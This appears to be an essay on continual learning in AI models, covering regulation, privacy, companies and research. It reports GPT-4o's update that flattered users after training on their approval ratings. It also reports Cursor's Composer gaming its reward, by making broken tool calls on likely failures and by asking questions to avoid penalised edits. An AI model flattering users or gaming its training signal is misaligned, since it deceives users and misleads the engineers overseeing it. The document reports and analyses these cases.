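The GPT-4o case is more relevant to current models because nobody attacked the model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. The company explained in May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened the one that had kept flattery in check.

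Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, and the company went ahead.

OpenAI's staff, rather than the model itself, chose the ratings as a signal, ran the training and approved the result. A model that updated itself this way would have had the same misleading signal and no testers to raise doubts. OpenAI could recover quickly because it still had the previous version. A provider could do the same with a self-updating model if it kept regular copies, though restoring one would also erase anything useful the model had learned since.

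In both cases, learning from users is more expensive because someone has to filter what the users teach. Filtering is easier inside one firm, because the bookkeeper has no reason to corrupt her own assistant and her corrections are about facts she knows. No careful company could sell a public chatbot that updates shared weights from everyone's unfiltered feedback.

### Rules for products that change after sale

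Some regulators already have rules for software that learns. Under US law, a medical device maker normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The maker can then carry out those changes without applying again.

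The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, retraining, tests and release of each update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and how the maker will control the risks

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, as long as the updated model finds at least as many strokes on a separate set of test scans. The guidance also allows plans to include updates that the software makes automatically and updates that differ between hospitals. However, the device must keep its intended use, so the company would have to apply again if the model started to look for tumours as well.

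The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. A provider must assess such a system against the law's requirements before selling it, and again after any substantial modification. Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of what it later learns from.

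The Act originally set these rules to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, and the Parliament and the member states backed the new dates in 2026.

General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude have been subject to separate obligations since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission starting a year later. Providers must keep their technical documentation current. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats further training by the same provider as part of one model's life cycle, so an update does not create a legally new model. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a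 third of the computation used to train the original. Training an adapter on one firm's corrections would use a tiny fraction of that computation.

Neither US nor EU rules ban learning after sale, but both require the maker to describe the learning in advance. This is easy for a stroke detector that will see more scans, but hard for an assistant that decides for itself what to learn. In regulated products, the law therefore adds paperwork and testing to planned updates and effectively blocks open-ended ones, since each unplanned change could require a new assessment. These rules for high-risk products don't cover an ordinary bookkeeping assistant.

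### Private data in the weights

Bookkeeping records contain personal data, such as salaries and bank details, and a model that learns from them may reveal this data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of these passages appeared in only one training document. If a shared model learned from every firm's accounts, one firm might be able to extract a competitor's payroll.

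Providers have promised business customers not to train shared models on their data. OpenAI, for example, told users of its fine-tuning service that it would never use their data to train other models. A private adapter is compatible with such a promise, but shared learning from customers' data would break it unless they agreed. Separate weights for each customer are therefore the safest design for privacy, but one shared model is the cheapest to run.

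Training a model on personal data also makes deletion requests harder to meet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, and a company normally has a month to respond. The company can find and delete a stored note in seconds, but it can't find and delete a single record in a model's weights.

The most reliable way to remove a record is to go back to a copy of the model from before it learned the record and train again without it. Suppose an assistant updates every night, and on day 100 a former employee asks the provider to delete data that the assistant learned on day 10. The provider would have to restore the copy from day 9 and redo about 90 updates. It would also need to have kept that copy and all the other training data, which creates another privacy risk. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods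 that remove a record's influence without this much retraining, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.

It is not settled whether the law always requires this. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that whether a model contains personal data must be decided case by case, based partly on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. In the United States, a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent, as well as the data. If a model had kept learning after such training, an order like this could cover every later version.

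Adapters also reduce this problem. If each customer has a separate one, a provider can delete it when the customer leaves, and retraining it after a deletion request takes far less computation than retraining the whole model. Privacy obligations therefore nearly rule out training a shared model on confidential data, but they only add work when each customer's data trains a separate adapter. For the bookkeeper's correction about April, a note in a file that she can read and erase is still the easiest way to comply.

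## What companies gain from models that learn, and who is working on it

A company will accept the costs of testing, serving and deleting learned data if customers pay enough for a model that learns. Suppose the bookkeeper has to teach an assistant 200 facts and habits about her firm, at five minutes each. That takes nearly 17 hours, or about $670 of her time at $40 an hour. The assistant is then worth more to her than it was on the first day, and a rival that starts from nothing has to be at least $670 better or cheaper to justify switching.

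How easily a customer can switch providers depends on where the model's lessons are stored. The customer could copy a file of notes into a rival's product, but would have to leave an adapter behind. A provider therefore has a commercial reason to store lessons in weights even when notes would serve the customer equally well, although it then has to repeat the training for each new base model.

### Recommenders

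Advertising and recommendation companies have trained on live data for more than a decade. Xinran He and colleagues at Facebook reported in *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) that retraining a model daily instead of weekly reduced its prediction error by about 1 percent, a small improvement that applied to a very large number of advertisements.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, described a faster system called Monolith in 2022. Most of the weights in a recommender are in a large table, with a row for each user, video or other item. Only a small share of the rows change in any minute, so Monolith can send the changed rows to the servers about every minute. It updates the rest of the network about once a day. On each day of a week-long live test on an advertising model, a standard measure of ranking quality was 14 to 18 percent higher than with batch training.

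Recommenders are an unusually easy case for continual learning because every click or skipped video is a label that arrives within seconds, and a bad recommendation does little harm. The bookkeeper, by contrast, may not find out about a wrong quarterly total until the firm files its taxes.

### Cursor's models

Suggesting code is nearly as easy, since a programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion almost at once. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward that Cursor uses to train its Tab model. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user doesn't, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

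0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so the model learns when to show nothing as well as what to suggest.

The Tab model trained this way had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate, but it also made 21 percent fewer suggestions. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and mainly gained fewer interruptions. For example, if the old acceptance rate were 30 percent (an invented figure), 100 suggestions would have produced 30 acceptances and 70 rejections. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, with about 30 acceptances and 49 rejections.

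The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each update to collect data for the next one. At 400 million requests a day, a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours covers 25 to 33 million requests. Jackson and colleagues called this approach unusual in 2025. They wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model every few months.

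In 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then tests whether the new version has become worse at anything, and releases it if the results are good. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the code, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses were 10.3 percent faster. These gains are modest, but a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day might accumulate many of them.

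Composer also learned to exploit mistakes in the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a penalty. Later it started asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward couldn't penalise code it hadn't written. Engineers corrected the reward in both cases. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live training than in simulated training, because real users complain when a model doesn't help them. That is true of broken tool calls but less so of flattery, as OpenAI found when it rewarded GPT-4o for users' approval.

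Cursor's method teaches Composer what programmers generally want, which is valuable to Cursor but is not the on-the-job learning Patel describes. It would not teach an assistant about the bookkeeper's April start, because the training signal is so noisy that each update needs a very large batch, in which one firm's correction would have almost no effect. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations.

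A company can also improve a product a great deal through an ordinary model release. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that users accepted and kept 20 percent more suggested characters with a newly trained Copilot model. GitHub had found that training for acceptance alone could favour many short, simple suggestions. Cursor's published acceptance rate doesn't account for the size of a suggestion, although the full reward it trains on does.

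### Factories

Manufacturers also have a use for models that learn, because their products and materials keep changing. One project tested a method called ReCL on data from a high-volume precision machining process at the engineering company Bosch, and then on live machine data. According to the Munich research centre MCML, ReCL uses the model itself as its memory of earlier data and produced large performance gains in all of these tests. Using the model as memory resembles the self-generated replay that Marek and colleagues used with language models.

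Some commercial software already offers continual learning. MVTec (2025) added it to HALCON, its software for inspecting products with cameras. When a supplier changes the colour or surface of a part, a factory can retrain its classifier, typically with five to ten images. MVTec says the feature resists forgetting, but a vendor's announcement is weak evidence of how well it does so. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for industrial inspection, warns that good scores don't guarantee a system is ready for use, and that a system can accumulate errors if nobody monitors changes in production.

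These systems do much less than a language model, so a factory can list the abilities its inspection software must keep and test all of them after each update.

### When updating is cheaper than retraining

Continual learning can be more efficient than retraining, although the commercial argument cites efficiency as a reason to avoid it. Suppose a company collects one unit of data a year for five years. If it retrains from scratch each year on all its data, it processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units. If it continues training the same model on each year's new data, plus one unit of replayed older data each year after the first, it processes 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 units.

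*Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) found savings of this kind in image classification. When new classes arrived repeatedly, continued training matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch at each stage and used much less computation in total. It is harder to say how much energy this approach would save with large language models. At a 2025 seminar on continual learning, Andrew Bagdanov of the University of Florence noted that the field still lacked a systematic comparison of how its methods trade accuracy against energy.

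Updating as often as possible isn't always best either. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) trained a program to decide when a model in use needs retraining, taking into account computing costs, engineering work and the risk of disruption. Labels arrived late, as they often do in business, and a cautious policy did better than both common rules of thumb and a fixed schedule that retrained equally often.

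### What would count as serious effort

The claim that companies will neglect continual learning is hard to test without a standard for serious effort. A reasonable standard would have five criteria: enough money to last several years, experienced staff, computing power to test ideas on large models, results on models near the frontier, and products that customers use. A press release about "learning AI" meets none of these criteria, though a project can be serious without meeting all five.

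The whole process of training Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million. At that price, $15 million would pay for about five such runs, with nothing left for salaries, and $1.1 billion would pay for 400. A small company can avoid most of this cost by starting from a pretrained open model.

### New companies

The largest investment is in Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by David Silver, who led much of Google DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) reports that the round was Europe's largest ever seed financing and valued the company at $5.1 billion after the investment. The company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. Huang and Lin, two investors at Sequoia Capital, explain in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that an agent will learn endlessly from the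 consequences of its actions, without pretraining or imitating people.

That would change the weights, and no one has funded a more direct alternative to frozen models on this scale. But it might not lead to an assistant that learns on the job. Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", so Ineffable could train a very capable system in simulation and then freeze it for customers like any other model.

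Oak Lab, which Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed founded in July 2026, focuses more clearly on learning that never stops. Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need a thorough reworking (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak's algorithms learn in real time without storing or replaying data, according to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Cole, 2026). Replaying stored data is the remedy for forgetting that has worked best so far, so Oak has to prevent forgetting another way. Neither article mentions how much money the company has.

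Oak's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Reading one bit from the memory chips in today's AI hardware takes roughly 4 picojoules. At 4 bits per weight, reading a trillion weights once would take about 16 joules, so 20 watts would allow little more than one reading per second and leave almost no energy to calculate or learn. Oak would need different hardware, or a model that uses only a small part of its weights at any moment.

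Trajectory has less money but already has business customers, including Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and Decagon, which makes customer service agents. It raised $15 million to build a platform that trains companies' models on what happens in their products, including users' corrections, edits and repeated attempts (Chowdhry, 2026, *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning*). Some of these systems are already in use. In effect, Trajectory sells other companies the kind of training loop that Cursor built for itself, but it has not yet published comparable measurements.

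Adaption Labs does not change the main model's weights. In *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million for her AI* (Kahn, 2026), Hooker, the company's co-founder and formerly vice president of research at Cohere, said continuous learning was probably the most important problem she had worked on. One of the company's methods keeps a collection of small adapters and picks one to suit each question. Another changes the probabilities of the possible answers as the model writes. Both make a model more adaptable, but neither shows by itself that the model will remember a lesson days later. That depends on whether the system adds or improves adapters as it gains experience.

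NeoCognition raised $40 million to build agents that learn the rules and relationships of the workplace they operate in. The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience* reports that the company had about 15 employees and no public product, and had not disclosed its method in detail. So the agents' "world model" of a workplace could be a set of weights or a well-organised set of notes. Mem0, a retrieval system that did fairly well on Continual Learning Bench, uses notes. The company behind it announced $24 million of funding in 2025.

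Ineffable, Adaption, NeoCognition, Mem0 and Trajectory have raised about $1.23 billion between them, nine-tenths of it by Ineffable. How well funded the field is therefore depends on whether Ineffable counts as a continual learning company. Kahn writes only that Silver's approach could lead to models that learn continuously "in some configurations".

### Public funding

The British government's research funding agency is supporting the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which brings together five research groups from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. At its launch in September 2026, Jim Naismith of the University of Oxford said the lab would look for "high risk, high reward breakthroughs outside the current LLM approach". BOLD studies open-ended learning, in which systems keep finding new things to learn. This overlaps with continual learning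 but is not the same.

*Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reports a combined total for two laboratories, which is less than a tenth of Ineffable's first round. BOLD can supplement its share with computing power from partners such as Nvidia and AMD. It also intends to publish its work openly, which a start-up has less reason to do.

### What the large laboratories have published and shipped

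Google has published the most on changing a model's weights. Its researchers developed Titans and Nested Learning, though the largest model in either project had 8 billion weights. Google DeepMind has also worked on agents that learn from their own practice. SIMA 2, which it announced in November 2025, plays three-dimensional video games. After learning from human players, it can practise in a new game while a Gemini model sets tasks and estimates how well it did. The record of that practice helps train the next version of SIMA, so learning accumulates from one version to the next, but only in games.

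OpenAI and Anthropic have shipped memory products that condense past conversations or organise notes, but neither has announced a general model whose weights keep changing as people use it. The statements by Amodei and Sholto Douglas suggest that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, but they don't show how many people work on it. Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher interested in the problem, left OpenAI in January 2026 and said he wanted to explore types of research that were hard to do there. He founded Core Automation, which Kahn lists among the companies pursuing continuous learning. His departure is consistent with OpenAI having concentrated its resources on a different approach, though it doesn't prove that the company neglected this one.

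In October 2025, Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a service that lets customers train adapters for open models without running their own hardware. In *On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from the same month, Kevin Lu and colleagues at the company trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18 to 36 percent, but its score for following instructions fell from 85 to 79 percent. They then used the original model as a teacher to restore the old behaviour. The instruction-following score recovered to 83 percent, and the score on the documents rose further, to 41 percent. A company could repeat these two steps whenever it had new documents, though the experiment covered only one round.

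Safe Superintelligence has talked about learning after release more than any other company, but it has published the least about how to achieve it. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that the company had raised $3 billion, and described a system that would start out like a very able, eager 15-year-old and learn particular jobs once people put it to work. When Patel asked how models could be made to generalise as people do, Sutskever replied that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". The company has enough money and staff to be taken seriously, but outsiders can't judge its results.

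### Long tasks and cheaper models

Evidence of spending on long tasks is much easier to find. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on practice environments for reinforcement learning. That is nearly as much as Ineffable's entire funding, and it would cover only one part of Anthropic's training. Companies spend on long tasks because an agent that can finish a day's work is worth more to a customer than one that can finish ten minutes' work.

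Smaller companies are doing the same. In May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which is designed for long-running tasks, as Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Cursor*. Cursor avoided the cost of pretraining by starting from the same open checkpoint as Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It then improved the model with more reinforcement learning.

Companies are therefore pursuing long-horizon ability, contrary to the prediction that they would neglect it, but they may still neglect the zero-shot part. A laboratory that builds a practice environment for every profitable kind of work can sell agents for that work even if they don't generalise to other work. In practice, the goals of selling agents and improving generalisation overlap, because nobody can build an environment for every customer's job, and a model that generalises needs fewer of them.

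Companies also compete on price. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports an average cost per coding task of $0.44 for Composer 2.5 in its fast mode and $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting in Claude Code. The comparison somewhat overstates Composer's price advantage, because few customers would use the maximum setting for every task. Still, Cursor is pursuing low prices, long tasks and learning from use in the same family of models. A preference for efficient models can coexist with research on learning, and may encourage it when a company can use live feedback to make a small model good enough for its own customers.

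### What academic researchers have been optimising

University research on continual learning could make up for some neglect by companies if it addressed the problems companies have, but for years much of it addressed a different one. *Continual Learning: Applications and the Road Forward* (2023), by Eli Verwimp and colleagues, examined papers from four major machine learning conferences and found that most limited how much old data a method could store, while computing costs got much less attention.

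For a company, storing data usually costs much less than training on it. A trillion tokens of text take up about 4 terabytes, which cost around $1,000 a year to keep in ordinary cloud storage. Pretraining Olmo 3 cost about $400,000 per trillion tokens, at the same rate of two dollars per processor-hour. Processing the data once therefore costs about 400 times as much as storing it for a year, so deleting old data to save space makes little sense.

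The choice of limit also affects which methods look best. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023), Ameya Prabhu and colleagues gave each method the same small amount of computation per step on large image datasets. Elaborate methods for preventing forgetting did no better than a simple one that stored the data and trained on random samples from it. The extra computation the elaborate methods needed would have been better used for more training.

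Storage limits do make sense when a company has no right to keep the data. A hospital may have to delete patients' scans, and a provider can't keep the bookkeeper's payroll data indefinitely just because it might be useful for replay. But a method designed for that situation should also be tested to confirm that the model's weights don't reveal the deleted data, because measuring storage doesn't check this.

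Researchers have begun to question the field's usual problems and goals. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) argues that the field has concentrated too much on classifiers that learn new categories one after another, and that its methods often fail on other problems, such as controlling robots. In October 2025, 23 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to discuss large pretrained models. Their report, *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, edited by Christopher Kanan, Martin Mundt and colleagues, calls for tests with realistic limits on computation, in areas such as personalisation over time. In his talk, Kanan said that "storage is cheap, data is abundant, compute is precious." He proposed maximising the abilities a model keeps and transfers for each unit of computation, rather than minimising forgetting, which he called the wrong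 goal.

Some newer benchmarks are closer to real uses, but the tests have changed more slowly than the aims of the research. *ContinualDrive* (2026), for example, tests updates to the planning software of self-driving cars. But *InCLAD* still discusses standard budgets for computation and memory among the practical matters beyond its present scope.

*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem for companies that academic work has mostly missed. Most research follows one model through a series of tasks, whereas companies keep replacing their base model. Suppose a bank has spent two years adapting a model to its work when a much better base model comes out. The bank can keep the old model and accept its limits, or pay to teach the new one everything again. Methods that prevent forgetting within one model don't help with this choice.

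Jiang and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, suggest storing lessons in forms that can outlive a model, such as training data distilled from the old version and tests that apply to both the old and new versions. They also want every update to be reversible and to pass a comparison with the version it replaces. They reviewed more than 20 specialised models in programming, cybersecurity, healthcare, finance and law, and found that companies already used some of the necessary parts but rarely combined them into a reusable update process.

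### Hidden budgets and automated research

Laboratories don't publish how they divide their research budgets, so published papers and products show only the minimum effort going into continual learning, and the actual effort could be much larger. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. One percent of that would be about $50 million, as much as Adaption Labs has raised in total. OpenAI could be spending that much on continual learning, or nothing, without anyone outside knowing.

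When AI does research, staff numbers become a poorer measure of research effort. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Suppose a laboratory gives continual learning 2 percent of its research effort, and automation multiplies its total output by five. Continual learning would then get as much work as 10 percent of the laboratory's effort would have produced before, even if its share stayed at 2 percent.

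Output won't grow that much if computing power is the limit. Automated researchers can write the code for many experiments at once, but those experiments compete with all the others for the same processors. Research on continual learning needs a lot of computing power because some failures appear only after many rounds of training. Laboratories may therefore start automated researchers on problems that produce results within hours and that a program can score.
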